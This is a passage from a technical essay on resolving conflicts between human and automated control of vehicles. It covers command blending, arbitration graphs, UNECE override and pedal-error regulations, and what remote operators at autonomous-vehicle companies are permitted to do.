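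The inputs can be averaged physically or in software. *Steering Action-aware Adaptive Cruise Control for Teleoperated Driving* (Schimpe, Majstorovic and Diermeyer, 2022) distinguishes coupled from uncoupled shared control. In a coupled design, both parties act on the same mechanical part, such as the steering column, and whoever applies more force has authority. In an uncoupled design, the human's input reaches the vehicle's software as a signal, which the software can change before acting on it. A remote operator has no mechanical link to the wheels, so a blend with the operator's commands is normally uncoupled.

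Averaging two safe commands works well when every command between them is also safe. If one party wants to drive 20 cm left of the lane centre and the other 10 cm, 15 cm will be acceptable to both. But if an obstacle separates the two safe choices, the average can steer the vehicle into it.

Take a post 0.4 metres wide, straight ahead of a shuttle 2 metres wide. The employee asks to pass with the shuttle's centre 1.5 metres to the left of the post's centre, and the ADS asks for 1.5 metres to the right. Each path leaves 0.3 metres of clearance. With left as positive and equal weights, the result is:

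u = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 0

The shuttle drives straight into the post. To clear it, the shuttle's centre must be at least 1.2 metres to one side. The blended offset is 1.5 × (2a − 1) metres, where a is the weight, so changing the weight prevents a collision only if the new weight is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The blend is therefore safe only when one party has nearly all the control, which makes it effectively a ranking.

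Averaging causes the same problem with braking, though it is milder. The equal average of +2, −3 and −8 is −3, which is far too little braking if the pedestrian is real.

An ordinary blend combines one predicted path for the human with one for the automation. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) argues that when either has several reasonable paths, this is generally not the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the human. In that case, giving the two similar weights can produce an unsafe result. Giving the automation most of the weight overrides a safe human choice, and giving the human most of it means the automation doesn't help.

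The proposed remedy is to keep several safe paths under consideration and select the combination of human path and automated path that is most probable overall. In the post example, the automation ranks the right-hand path slightly higher but would take the left-hand one, because it is also safe and the employee has asked for it. This addresses the cause of the failure, but it depends on a good probability model of what the human intends, which is hard to get from one pull on a wheel. The 2015 paper includes no experiments. The 2016 paper supports its claim that the method does as well as any possible alternative with illustrations and theorems, so the claim calls for some caution.

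Some commands cannot be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* gives the example of a human choosing "up" while the automation chooses "right" on a grid. It converts both choices into probabilities and blends those, so the robot sometimes goes up and sometimes right. This makes the blend mathematically well defined, but few people would want a car to choose at random which side of a post to pass.

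### What the weight can depend on

A fixed weight is the simplest choice, but most published designs vary the weight, for example according to risk. Majstorović and colleagues describe a system that continuously rates the danger of the operator's steering and gives the automation more authority as the danger rises. Its developers tested it with human operators and a real vehicle. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021), a paper on unmanned aircraft, mentions a related method that calculates the weight by minimising a function of the human's command, the output of an avoidance controller and a field of imaginary forces around the obstacles.

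The weights can also depend on whether the driver and controller agree. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) multiplies the driver's steering angle by the controller's at each moment and adds up the products over a short recent period. If both have been steering the same way, the total is positive and the controller gets a larger share to relieve the driver. If the total is negative, the driver dominates. In the post example, this would let the employee steer left, provided that "dominates" means a weight of at least 0.9. It would also let the startled driver override the automation, because jerking the wheel against it makes the total negative.

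A third group of designs looks at how well the driver is coping. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, first estimate the set of states from which no steering or braking can prevent a collision. The machine stays out of the way until the vehicle comes near that set. Its share then depends on two measures:

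- **Avoidance ability** falls as the vehicle gets closer to the point where a collision is unavoidable.
- **Avoidance insight** compares the driver's present action with the best one available. It is 1 if the driver is doing the best thing possible and 0 if the action leads into a collision.

Each state has a safety value, which is negative when an escape exists and more negative when the escape is easier. If the best action has a value of −4 and the driver's has −1, insight is 0.25. The method learned these values from over 300 avoidance runs by four drivers, which data augmentation expanded to 31 million samples. On a real vehicle, it intervened close to the critical set and prevented collisions. However, the expanded data still comes from only four drivers, so it cannot contain habits that none of them had.

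Finally, a designer can shift authority without averaging commands. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025), the driver and the assistance system both apply torque to the steering wheel, and each has a cost function that penalises departures from its own desired path. The transition scales the driver's penalty by a and the system's by 1 − a. As a rises, the system's penalty for leaving its own path falls, so it applies less torque. The driver can feel this change through the wheel, but would not feel a change in a blending weight inside the software. The method suits a gradual takeover better than an emergency, because a driver and a system with different paths around an obstacle must still pass it on the same side.

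### Judging each case

In case-by-case arbitration, the arbiter estimates what each command would lead to and selects the one with the lowest expected cost J in the present situation s:

u = uₖ, where k is the party for which J(uₖ, s) is lowest

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless stop at the parked van counts as 1 unit of harm and hitting a pedestrian as 10,000. If p is the probability that the shape is a pedestrian, continuing has an expected harm of 10,000 × p, so the shuttle should brake whenever p exceeds 0.0001. Now suppose another vehicle is following closely, and braking carries a 50% chance of a rear-end crash that counts as 500 units, a risk the cautious rule ignores. The expected harm of braking rises to about 250, and the threshold to about 0.025.

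It has also made the pedestrian's safety depend on three numbers that somebody had to choose, and on a probability that the software may estimate badly. A tenfold error in p can reverse the result here, though it wouldn't affect a fixed ranking. The penalties must also be comparable between the parties. A planner can often calculate one for its own proposal, but a person who grabs the wheel doesn't supply one, so the arbiter has to guess what the person is trying to do and then estimate the penalty for it.

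### Arbitration graphs

Real vehicles rarely use one form alone. Arbitration graphs, which come from robot soccer, are one way to combine several. Orzechowski, Burger and Lauer (2020) adapted them to automated driving in *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme*. In these graphs, arbitrators choose between behaviour components, which are single abilities such as following a lane or parking.

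Each behaviour component has three functions. The invocation condition determines whether it can start now, the commitment condition determines whether it can continue, and the command function produces its output, such as a trajectory. A lane-change component, for example, can start only if there is a large enough gap. It then stays committed until the whole vehicle is in the new lane or, if the gap closes, back in the old one.

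An arbitrator uses only these conditions and general information such as cost, not the inner workings of each behaviour. It can choose by priority, in a set sequence, at random or by lowest cost. An arbitrator can also be an option for a higher arbitrator, which gives the graph its levels. A priority list at the top can therefore contain a case-by-case choice further down.

The cost choice in the 2020 simulation used expected speed in km/h with a minus sign, plus 10 for every lane change still needed to follow the route and 5 for changing lane now. At one point the vehicle was in the left lane and had to turn right soon:

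- Following the lane cost −25.0 + 10 = −15.0.
- Changing to the right cost −33.4 + 5 = −28.4.

The vehicle changed lane and later made two lane changes in a row to reach an exit, although nobody had programmed a double lane change. Orzechowski and colleagues nevertheless advise designers to use cost arbitrators rarely and with simple cost functions, because a cost that combines many hidden aims is hard to understand. Their advice also suits conflicts between people, because an investigator may later have to explain the choice in court.

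Their full graph puts collision avoidance first in its top-level priority list. When a crash is imminent, this behaviour chooses between an emergency stop and an evasive manoeuvre based on expected damage. Parking, intersections, urban driving and motorway driving rank below it, and a safe stop comes last, for when no other behaviour is available.

Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, added a veto. The arbitrator sorts the available options, takes the command from the first and runs a safety check on it. If the command fails, the arbitrator moves to the next option. For driving, every planned trajectory must come with a fail-safe trajectory, and the command fails if that fail-safe trajectory overlaps with anywhere other road users could be in the worst case. Fallbacks rank below the normal behaviours and continue the last manoeuvre, follow the fail-safe trajectory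 or, finally, make an emergency stop. The emergency stop skips the check because the vehicle must always have a command it can execute.

To test this, the developers deliberately made the lane-change condition too optimistic in a simulation. Without the check, the vehicle began a lane change at 1.9 seconds in front of a fast car and crashed at 5.3 seconds. With it, the lane change failed the check and the vehicle stayed in its lane until the car had passed. Because the developers planned the fault and simulated it in software, the experiment confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often it would prevent crashes. As Spieker and colleagues acknowledge, safety now depends mainly on the assumptions inside the check.

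### Teleoperation as a behaviour in the graph

Researchers in Karlsruhe and Munich then used the same structure for remote operation. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* adds teleoperation as another behaviour component and places it first in the top priority list. Teleoperation becomes available when the vehicle has stood still for 25 seconds, and it remains committed until the operator requests its end. The existing driving software needed no changes.

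The demonstration had two simulated scenarios on a one-lane road. In the first, the vehicle mistook a smoking manhole cover for an obstacle and stopped after 6 seconds. Teleoperation became active at 31 seconds. The operator studied the scene and, at 57 seconds, moved the point beyond which the vehicle was not allowed to drive. The vehicle planned a new trajectory through the supposed obstacle, the operator approved it at 61 seconds, and automated driving resumed at 78 seconds. In the second scenario, a concrete barrier blocked the lane between solid lines, and the operator drew a polygon that added the hard shoulder to the drivable area.

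Both vehicles got past, though the one in the first case stood still for nearly a minute. The scenarios show that a remote operator can be added to an existing priority list and removed from it cleanly, but they did not test a conflict, since no second party gave a command while the operator was in charge.

The position of the emergency stop matters most in such a conflict, but the paper's graph omits the fallback layers for simplicity. If a manufacturer put teleoperation at the top of the 2020 graph, it would outrank collision avoidance. The safety of a pedestrian who stepped out during a remote manoeuvre would then depend on the operator, or on a check of the teleoperation trajectory itself. The paper names the 2024 check as the planned way to handle surroundings that change after the operator's input.

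In the manhole scenario, a check that uses the vehicle's own list of obstacles would reject the operator's trajectory, because it runs through the object the operator has just declared harmless. Ignoring the whole area instead would bring back the risk of missing a pedestrian in an area marked as free space. Collision avoidance should probably rank above teleoperation, with the operator's correction applying to only one detected object, so that anything new in the same place still triggers the brake.

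### Different rules for steering, braking and permission

The examples so far point to a different form for each kind of command. Braking has a natural order from weak to strong, so "the strongest request wins" is workable, with exceptions for places where stopping is dangerous. Steering has no safe direction in general. Left is no more cautious than right, so somebody has to win, by rank or by an assessment of the two paths. For permission to proceed, the cautious rule requires every party with a say to agree:

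go = g₁ AND g₂ AND … AND gₙ

One refusal is enough to keep the vehicle where it is. An approval also needs an expiry time.

Schimpe and colleagues built a remote driving system that separates speed from steering. The vehicle may reduce the operator's speed but never changes the steering. It works in three steps, 20 times a second:

1. The software simulates a range of steering actions, from the fastest turn to the left to the fastest turn to the right, each with braking to a standstill within two seconds.
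2. It finds the shortest distance that the vehicle could travel on any of these paths before hitting something.
3. It limits the speed so that the vehicle can stop within that distance.

The vehicle can thus stop safely however the operator steers. In a simulation with five fixed obstacles along a straight route, the vehicle slowed from 5 m/s to about 4 and then to about 2 as the gaps narrowed, and stopped before the fourth obstacle, which it could not pass without steering. A comparison system that could also correct the steering passed the fourth obstacle with a small deviation and stopped before the fifth, which would have required a much larger one. In another test, a human operator drove a 1:10-scale vehicle, and the system stopped it when the operator's steering would have led to a collision.

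The speed-only rule therefore causes some unnecessary standstills, but the vehicle never turns in a direction its operator did not choose. For a remote driver, that seems a fair trade-off at low speed. It is less convincing at higher speed, where there may be room to steer around something but not enough to stop. The tests included no moving obstacles, so they don't show how the rule would perform with the pedestrian behind the van.

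Separate rules for steering and acceleration can produce commands that are feasible alone but not together, because tyres have a limited amount of grip for braking and turning combined. If the ADS brakes at full strength while the employee pulls the wheel hard, the vehicle may skid. After the rules have produced a steering angle and an acceleration, a last step has to check that the vehicle can carry out both at once.

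### Why the arbiter belongs on board

An arbiter in the control centre would receive the operator's commands immediately, but signals from the vehicle would arrive late. If the mobile network took 0.1 seconds in each direction, a braking request from the vehicle's own sensors would take 0.2 seconds to reach the arbiter and return as a command. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. If the connection failed, the vehicle would have no arbiter. An on-board arbiter can brake without the network and can stop the vehicle if remote commands no longer arrive.

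Published designs follow this logic. In the shared control systems that Majstorović and colleagues surveyed, the operator's steering and pedal inputs reach the vehicle as requests, which an onboard controller executes or overrides.

A remote operator's command can arrive late and still be better than the on-board automation's choice. In one of Trautman's examples, a remote operator sees that a passage between moving obstacles is about to close and directs the vehicle to the right. The command arrives a second late, and then the connection drops. An arbiter that gives little weight to old commands follows the automation into the passage and has to swerve when the sensors detect the movement. An arbiter should therefore probably treat a late warning differently from a late "go". Slowing down on old advice usually does little harm, whereas moving off on it can hurt someone.

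Conflicts between people in the control centre are an exception, because the centre can settle them before it sends any commands to the vehicle. The framework by Wolf and colleagues offers a convenient way to do this, since a fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes its remote operator. If the centre lets only one person hold that role for each vehicle, the onboard arbiter has only one remote party to deal with.

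### Preventing rapid switching

When two options are almost equally good, small changes in the sensor data can repeatedly reverse the choice. An arbiter that runs 20 times a second could in principle switch that often, and the vehicle would alternate between two paths without completing either. If the paths pass on either side of an obstacle, the vehicle can end up heading between them, much as it can with blending.

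Hysteresis prevents this by making a new choice earn its place. The arbiter switches from the current party k to another party j only if the improvement exceeds a margin h:

switch if J(uⱼ, s) < J(uₖ, s) − h

If the current plan has a cost of 10 and the alternative's cost varies between 9.8 and 10.2, an arbiter without a margin changes its choice every time the alternative's cost crosses 10. With a margin of h = 1, it keeps the current plan until the alternative's cost falls below 9. Orzechowski and colleagues built hysteresis into their cost arbitrator to prevent this repeated switching.

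A minimum hold time serves the same purpose: after each switch, the arbiter keeps the new party in control for a set period. This works even when costs are unavailable, as in a ranking whose top party repeatedly touches and releases the wheel. Commitment conditions are a third method. The Karlsruhe and Munich work is an extreme case, in which teleoperation requires 25 seconds of standstill to begin and an explicit request to end.

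None of this should delay an emergency brake. With a hold time of one second, a vehicle at 50 km/h would travel almost 14 metres before it could react. The brake should act at once, and the arbiter should release it only when the danger has been gone for a moment. If the remote operator's foot is still on the accelerator by then, the vehicle should wait until the operator has lifted it and pressed again, because the old command dates from before the pedestrian appeared.

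## Driver against vehicle: when a human input should cancel the automation, and when it should not

German law gives a driver the right to override an automated function at any time, but it doesn't define how to tell a deliberate steering input from an accidental one, such as a knee against the wheel. Those rules are in technical regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which many countries apply when they approve a new car model. Five of these regulations deal with conflicts between driver and vehicle, and they differ on which takes priority.

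### How a car recognises an override

The basic signal is steering torque, which measures how hard someone is twisting the wheel. How long the torque lasts helps to filter out accidental knocks. Sensors in the rim can detect whether a hand is on the wheel, and a camera can track where the driver is looking. The car can also measure how far and how fast the driver presses the pedals.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) combines several of these signals. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the system steers and controls speed at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A pull on the wheel overrides the system only above a threshold, which the manufacturer must define as a force and a duration and vary according to whether the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head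 mainly towards the driving task. The regulation's override clause gives no figures in newtons or seconds, so manufacturers choose their own and justify them to the body that assesses the car. The clause also doesn't specify whether attentiveness should raise or lower the threshold, though presumably an attentive driver should need less force.

The threshold no longer applies once the system has asked the driver to take over, or has begun a minimum risk manoeuvre because nobody responded. An attentive driver can then switch the system off just by taking hold of the wheel. This is sensible because a driver who takes the wheel just after a request is probably responding to it.

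Under Regulation 157, steering or pedal inputs switch the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Read literally, this means a knee pressed hard enough against the wheel can briefly override the automated steering but can't end automated driving. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off.

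Gaze is least useful for judging the startled driver from the previous section, who has just looked up from a phone and so has both eyes on the road when jerking the wheel. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Its original version counts a driver who has looked away as visually engaged again after looking back for long enough to suit the situation, with a minimum of 200 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels only 5.6 metres in that time, and a driver can hardly take in a traffic scene so quickly. According to the regulation's introduction, driver monitoring cannot yet assess cognitive disengagement directly. A manufacturer could raise the steering threshold for a second or two after a long glance away, which would stop some startled jerks but would also obstruct a driver who looked up because someone sounded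 a horn at a real hazard.

### What a threshold costs

If the threshold is too low, drivers will cancel the automation without meaning to steer. Because real emergencies are rare, most overrides can be accidental even when the threshold rejects nearly all accidental contacts. Suppose, hypothetically, that drivers brush or lean on the wheel 1,000 times for every emergency pull, and that the threshold rejects 99% of these contacts. Ten still get through, so about ten out of every eleven overrides are accidental.

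If the threshold is too high, the driver has to struggle against the automated steering, for example when a lane-keeping assistant misreads the markings and steers towards the next lane. For ordinary lane keeping in a car, Regulation 171 limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. If the acceleration rises steadily at that rate to its limit, the car moves sideways by about 0.1 metres in half a second and 0.8 metres in a full second. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. A system that waits half a second before accepting the driver's pull therefore leaves most of that margin, but one that waits a full second leaves none, even before counting the time the driver needs to notice the fault.

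A designer can soften the trade-off by letting a hard pull on the wheel override the automation at once and requiring a light one to last longer. Regulation 171 still limits the force needed to override steering assistance to 50 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of five kilograms. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is 9.5 newton-metres of torque, which most adults can manage with one hand. The regulation sets no minimum force, although it allows small corrections, such as steering around a pothole, without a full override.

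Regulation 157 does the reverse, requiring protection against unintended steering input without setting a maximum force. The difference fits what each driver is supposed to be doing. A driver supervising an assistance system should have hands and eyes ready, so a touch on the wheel is probably deliberate. A driver whom the automation has relieved of the driving task might be reading, and is more likely to bump the wheel by accident.

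### Automatic evasive steering with a hand on the wheel

Some cars can steer around an obstacle in an emergency. UNECE covers this function in Regulation 79, its general regulation on steering equipment, and applies the 50-newton limit to it as well. A driver can therefore stop the manoeuvre with moderate force, even if stopping it is a mistake.

The case for such a function is strong at higher speeds. Suppose a car has to move two metres sideways to clear a stationary obstacle, and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². Ignoring the time the steering needs to build up, the move takes 0.9 seconds. At 100 km/h the car travels about 25 metres in that time, but it needs 48 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h both distances are about 12 metres, so steering offers no advantage.

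But those 25 metres are available only if the driver doesn't interfere. A driver who feels the wheel turn by itself may grip it and hold it straight. Doing so for 0.3 seconds at 100 km/h uses up 8 metres, a third of the available distance. If the grip resists with more than 50 newtons, it can cancel the manoeuvre. An older text of Regulation 79 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes overriding steering assistance as a deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road. Bracing against a moving wheel is hardly deliberate in that sense, but a torque sensor measures the same resistance in both cases.

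Decoupling is one possible remedy. If the steering wheel has no mechanical connection to the road wheels, or the car can suspend that connection, the road wheels can turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the driver's grip has no physical effect on the manoeuvre. The software must still treat a strong enough steering input as an override, because the 50-newton limit on the effort needed has no exception for braced arms.

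A coupled design has the advantage when the activation is false. If the car swerves for a shadow at 5 m/s², it uses up its 0.8 metres of space in less than 0.6 seconds, so a driver who needs a second to react will countersteer too late. In a coupled design, hands already on the wheel resist the swerve from the start, before the driver understands what is happening, and may keep the car in its lane. A decoupled design removes this passive resistance. Because the driver's grip limits mistaken manoeuvres as well as spoiling correct ones, an experiment that only uses real obstacles will make decoupling look better than it is. A fair experiment would include false activations and count the cars that leave their lane as well as the crashes avoided.

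The driver's right to override gives little protection against a false swerve that is over in half a second. It is safer to limit what the car may do without the driver, for instance by keeping evasive steering within the lane unless the sensors also confirm that the neighbouring lane is free.

### The clause that lets the car refuse

The introduction to Regulation 157 describes the driver as able to override the system at all times. But under a later clause, the system may reduce or suppress a driver's input to the wheel, brake or accelerator if it detects that the input is creating an imminent collision risk. The regulation defines this as a risk that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. At 100 km/h, a vehicle braking at 5 m/s² needs 77 metres to stop, so a stationary obstacle closer than that would count.

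Suppose a driver on a motorway steers sharply left while another car is alongside. If the driver was startled and the lane ahead is clear, suppressing the input prevents a crash. If the driver has seen a steel beam on the road that the sensors missed, suppressing it sends the car into the beam. In both cases the system correctly detects a sharp steering input and an occupied lane, but it can't determine from these why the driver is steering left.

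Even in the second case, refusing might be the better choice. Hitting the beam at reduced speed could do less harm than pushing another car off the road, and the people in that car had no part in the decision. The clause makes most sense as protection for them, and less sense when the system is only unsure whether the neighbouring lane is free, because it could then block a necessary manoeuvre that would not have caused a collision.

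The regulation allows the system to suppress a driver's input but doesn't require it to. One approved car may therefore obey a pull on the steering wheel that another would suppress, and a driver who changes cars may never learn of the difference. The car must at least record each suppression. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching itself off until the collision risk has passed. It isn't obvious how suppressing the input or delaying the switch-off fits with the German driver's right to override the system at any time.

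Applied literally to the brake pedal, the clause might let a car soften a driver's needless hard braking because another car is following closely. Manufacturers are unlikely to want to defend that in court. Under the ordinary braking rule, which is much simpler, the driver's braking overrides the system's when it is stronger. Together with automatic braking, this means in effect that the car follows the strongest braking request.

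### One pedal movement with two meanings

Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and light vans in urban traffic. According to UNECE, a driver can interrupt the braking at any time through a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator right down (kick-down). This lets the driver override the braking when the car brakes for a shadow with a lorry close behind. However, the system must also treat a fully pressed accelerator as a decision to keep going.

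Under Regulation 175, nearly the same movement counts as a mistake. The regulation covers acceleration control for pedal error and entered into force on 23 June 2025. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175* lists 59 parties. For a Japanese certification scheme, the transport ministry (MLIT) defines the error as pressing the accelerator while meaning to press the brake, in *急発進等抑制装置に係る先行個別認定の追加募集について* (2020). Older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to make this error, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*.

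MLIT's summary of the original regulation, *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*, describes the test. The car is stationary with an obstacle 1.0 or 1.5 metres ahead, and the driver presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it doesn't hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going with no obstacle there.

Without intervention, a car that accelerates at 4 m/s² would reach 10.2 km/h after 1.0 metre and 12.5 km/h after 1.5 metres. To pass, it may hit the obstacle at no more than 7.1 km/h in the first case and 8 km/h in the second. A 30% cut in speed removes about half the energy of the impact. The vehicle's intervention therefore takes priority over the accelerator, but the regulation does not require it to prevent the crash. A person standing between the car and a wall could still suffer serious injuries.

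A revised version of the rules also covers cars that are already creeping forward, as automatics do when the driver releases the brake. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026) lists a vehicle, a wall and a pedestrian as obstacles. In the creeping test, a car can pass despite a collision if it suppresses the acceleration by the moment of impact. This is weaker than the standing-start requirement, because the summary gives no maximum impact speed. Japan will apply the revised rules to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032.

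The certification scheme also covers two kinds of device that recognise the error differently. One intervenes only when it detects both a pedal error and a possible collision with something nearby. The other responds to the pedal error without checking for an obstacle. The check avoids interventions when a driver wants to pull away quickly on an open road, but the device won't intervene if its sensors miss an obstacle. The device without the check can still help in that case, but it makes more false interventions.

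Most false interventions at a standstill do little harm, because the car stays where it is or moves more slowly than the driver wanted, and the driver can try again. The important exception is a driver trapped on a level crossing with the barrier down ahead, who may need to drive through the barrier when the car will classify it as an obstacle about a metre away. Regulation 175 allows for deactivation and requires the car to show the driver when the function is off. But a driver with a train approaching will not look for a menu setting, so the override has to be quick to use and different from what a confused driver does. Pressing the accelerator harder can't be the override, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will do the same when the car fails to stop.

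The two regulations leave a gap for pedal errors at normal driving speeds. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について*, a planning paper for Japan's car safety ratings, finds that pedal-error crashes in moving cars occur at a wide range of speeds, from low to high, and suggests that they cause large losses to society. The ministry plans rating tests for this case from fiscal 2027 at the earliest. Until a rule covers it, a driver who means to brake at 40 km/h but floors the accelerator could cancel the emergency braking and speed up, because the car may accept the kick-down as a deliberate override.

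Regulators are still working on both sides of this problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a paper that France submitted in September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention in emergency braking. For pedal error, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists a driving-simulator scenario and a set of research questions from March 2026. Passing the test shows that a device can restrain a car in front of a known obstacle. The number of crashes it prevents depends on how often drivers make the error in conditions the device can recognise, and on how they respond when it restrains the car.

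### Partial overrides and what is still switched on

If steering and speed have separate priority rules, a driver can override one and leave the other to the automation. The driver then has to know which one the automation still controls.

| Driver's input | Assistance under Regulation 171 | Automated lane keeping under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control ends and stays off until the driver takes a separate action | The driver's braking takes priority |
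| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control yields, then resumes | The accelerator may take priority, but the system must still meet the regulation |
| Steers | Steering assistance yields at 50 newtons or less | Automated steering yields above the manufacturer's threshold, unless the system suppresses the input |
| Does any of these while holding the wheel | Only the matching part has to yield | An effective override switches the whole system off |

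Under Regulation 171, speed control returns by itself after the driver accelerates but not after the driver brakes. The reasoning is plausible, since a driver who brakes may have seen a danger that is still there, while one who accelerates probably just wanted to get past something. But drivers can't tell from the feel of the pedals whether speed control will return. The override clause for steering doesn't specify when assistance returns, so this can vary between manufacturers.

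Suppose a driver at 100 km/h steers around a piece of tyre, then takes both hands off the wheel, believing that the car is steering again when only the speed control is active. If the car is pointing one degree off the direction of the lane, it drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second and reaches the line in about 1.7 seconds. The system is not required to prompt the driver to hold the wheel until their hands have been off it for five seconds, or up to ten if they are visibly watching the road. The compulsory lane departure warning or prevention system should respond sooner, but by then the car is already at the edge of its lane.

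In the opposite partial override, the driver brakes to let someone merge, which cancels speed control but leaves steering assistance on. The wheel still makes small movements, which can lead the driver to think the whole system is active. On a level road, the driver will probably notice the loss of speed control because the car won't speed up by itself. On a long downhill stretch, the loss is easier to miss, and the driver may expect the car to slow for the next queue. Emergency braking remains available, but it acts late and may only reduce the force of the crash.

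Regulation 171 requires systems to be designed to avoid mode confusion and to inform the driver which features are active or on stand-by. It leaves open whether a sound or a vibration must accompany each change. Without such a cue, a driver who is watching the road as required may not see the dashboard symbol showing that the steering assistance has stopped, because the regulation's driver-monitoring rules don't count the dashboard as part of the area relevant to driving.

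Regulation 157 avoids some of this confusion by switching the whole system off when the driver overrides it using the steering wheel. The car must show that the system is off, and must also sound a warning unless it already did so when it asked the driver to take over. No other continuous steering or speed function may start automatically in its place, though a corrective steering function may fade out. Emergency systems stay on. If the driver brakes without touching the wheel, the automated steering continues while the system asks the driver to take over, which at least prevents the car from going unsteered.

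The two approaches can be used one after the other. While the danger lasts, the driver's steering and the car's braking should both take effect. Once it has passed, the car should either restore both its steering and braking functions or switch both off, and signal the change with a sound or vibration that the driver can notice without looking down. Leaving only one function on indefinitely saves the driver a button press, but that small benefit doesn't justify the confusion it can cause.

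### When the vehicle should win

The best argument for always letting the driver override the automation is that drivers see things sensors miss. An unconditional rule is also easy to learn, and it protects people from faulty automation, a danger the Boeing 737 MAX accidents made widely known. The rule also fits Regulation 171, under which the driver remains responsible for the vehicle throughout. It would be strange to blame a driver for a crash after the car had refused the command that would have prevented it.

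Pedal error fits this argument poorly because the driver doesn't intend the input. When a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake, cutting the power overrides the pedal but carries out the driver's intention, at least in part. A startled driver who swerves does intend to swerve, but is wrong about the road. Blocking the swerve means putting the car's assessment of the traffic above the driver's, which requires better evidence than cutting the power does.

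How much better depends on the harm of each error. Let p be the probability that obeying the driver would cause the crash the car predicts, H₁ the harm of that crash, and H₂ the harm of refusing a command that was right. Refusing is better on average if:

p > H₂ / (H₁ + H₂)

When a car is standing a metre from a shop window, suppose that wrongly refusing the driver's input does 1 unit of harm and a crash does 100. The car should then refuse if p, the probability that obeying would cause a crash, exceeds about 1%. For a swerve on a motorway, a wrongful refusal may be as harmful as a crash. With 100 units on each side, the car should refuse only if p exceeds 50%. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the cases doesn't depend on their exact values. It arises because a stationary car can usually wait without much harm.

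This supports the vehicle's priority in Regulation 175 fairly strongly, provided that the driver on the level crossing has a quick way to override it. It supports suppressing a steering input only when the sensors detect another road user in the car's new path, not when they merely fail to confirm that the path is clear. In every other steering conflict, the driver's input should take priority, because the car can rarely find out what the driver has seen.

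The hardest case is the accelerator during emergency braking. If the driver always has priority, a pedal error can cancel the braking. If the car always has priority, the driver can't override it when it brakes for no reason with a lorry behind. The driver's other inputs may help distinguish a pedal error from a deliberate override. A driver who steers towards a gap and accelerates is probably trying to escape, whereas one who holds the wheel straight and floors the accelerator towards a detected pedestrian has probably confused the pedals. Requiring a new press of the pedal, as for a remote operator after automatic braking, helps less here because some confused drivers will pump the pedal. Until tests with real drivers show how well these inputs indicate intent at speed, the car should at least keep braking when the driver floors the accelerator without steering and a pedestrian is clearly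 ahead.

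## Remote operator against vehicle: advice the vehicle may refuse, and commands it must follow

The main reason to let a driver behind the wheel win most steering conflicts is that the driver can see things the car's sensors miss. The case for letting a remote operator override the vehicle is weaker, because the operator sees nearly everything through the vehicle's own cameras, after a slight delay, and usually can't feel how the vehicle is moving. But the operator may still understand a scene that the software can't classify, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

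Manufacturers use two main designs. In an advice-only design, the remote operator can only offer assistance, which the ADS may reject. A remote-driving design lets the operator replace the ADS, though a few onboard safety functions can still intervene against the operator's commands. The choice of design also affects who is responsible for avoiding collisions. According to Shi and colleagues, the remote driver has this duty in remote driving and must watch continuously, though the vehicle's safety functions may help.

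### What seven companies let a remote operator do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff can do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, answered that its remote specialists can offer only information or advice, and that the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox described much the same arrangement. Tesla described one that goes further.

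| Company | What the remote operator can do | What the vehicle checks | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | Whether it can follow the suggestion safely | The ADS |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Current road conditions, and whether the command has expired | The ADS, which can reject, adjust or delay |
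| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another; occasionally direct it to move or stop | Its surroundings at the moment of execution | The ADS |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Whether the input could create a safety risk | The ADS |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the vehicle forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it | Connection quality and system health, with limits on speed and acceleration | The ADS on granting direct control, then the remote driver within the limits |
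| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; in rare cases prompt a slow move off the road | Whether a suggested path is safe in real time | The ADS; the letter doesn't specify this for the slow move |
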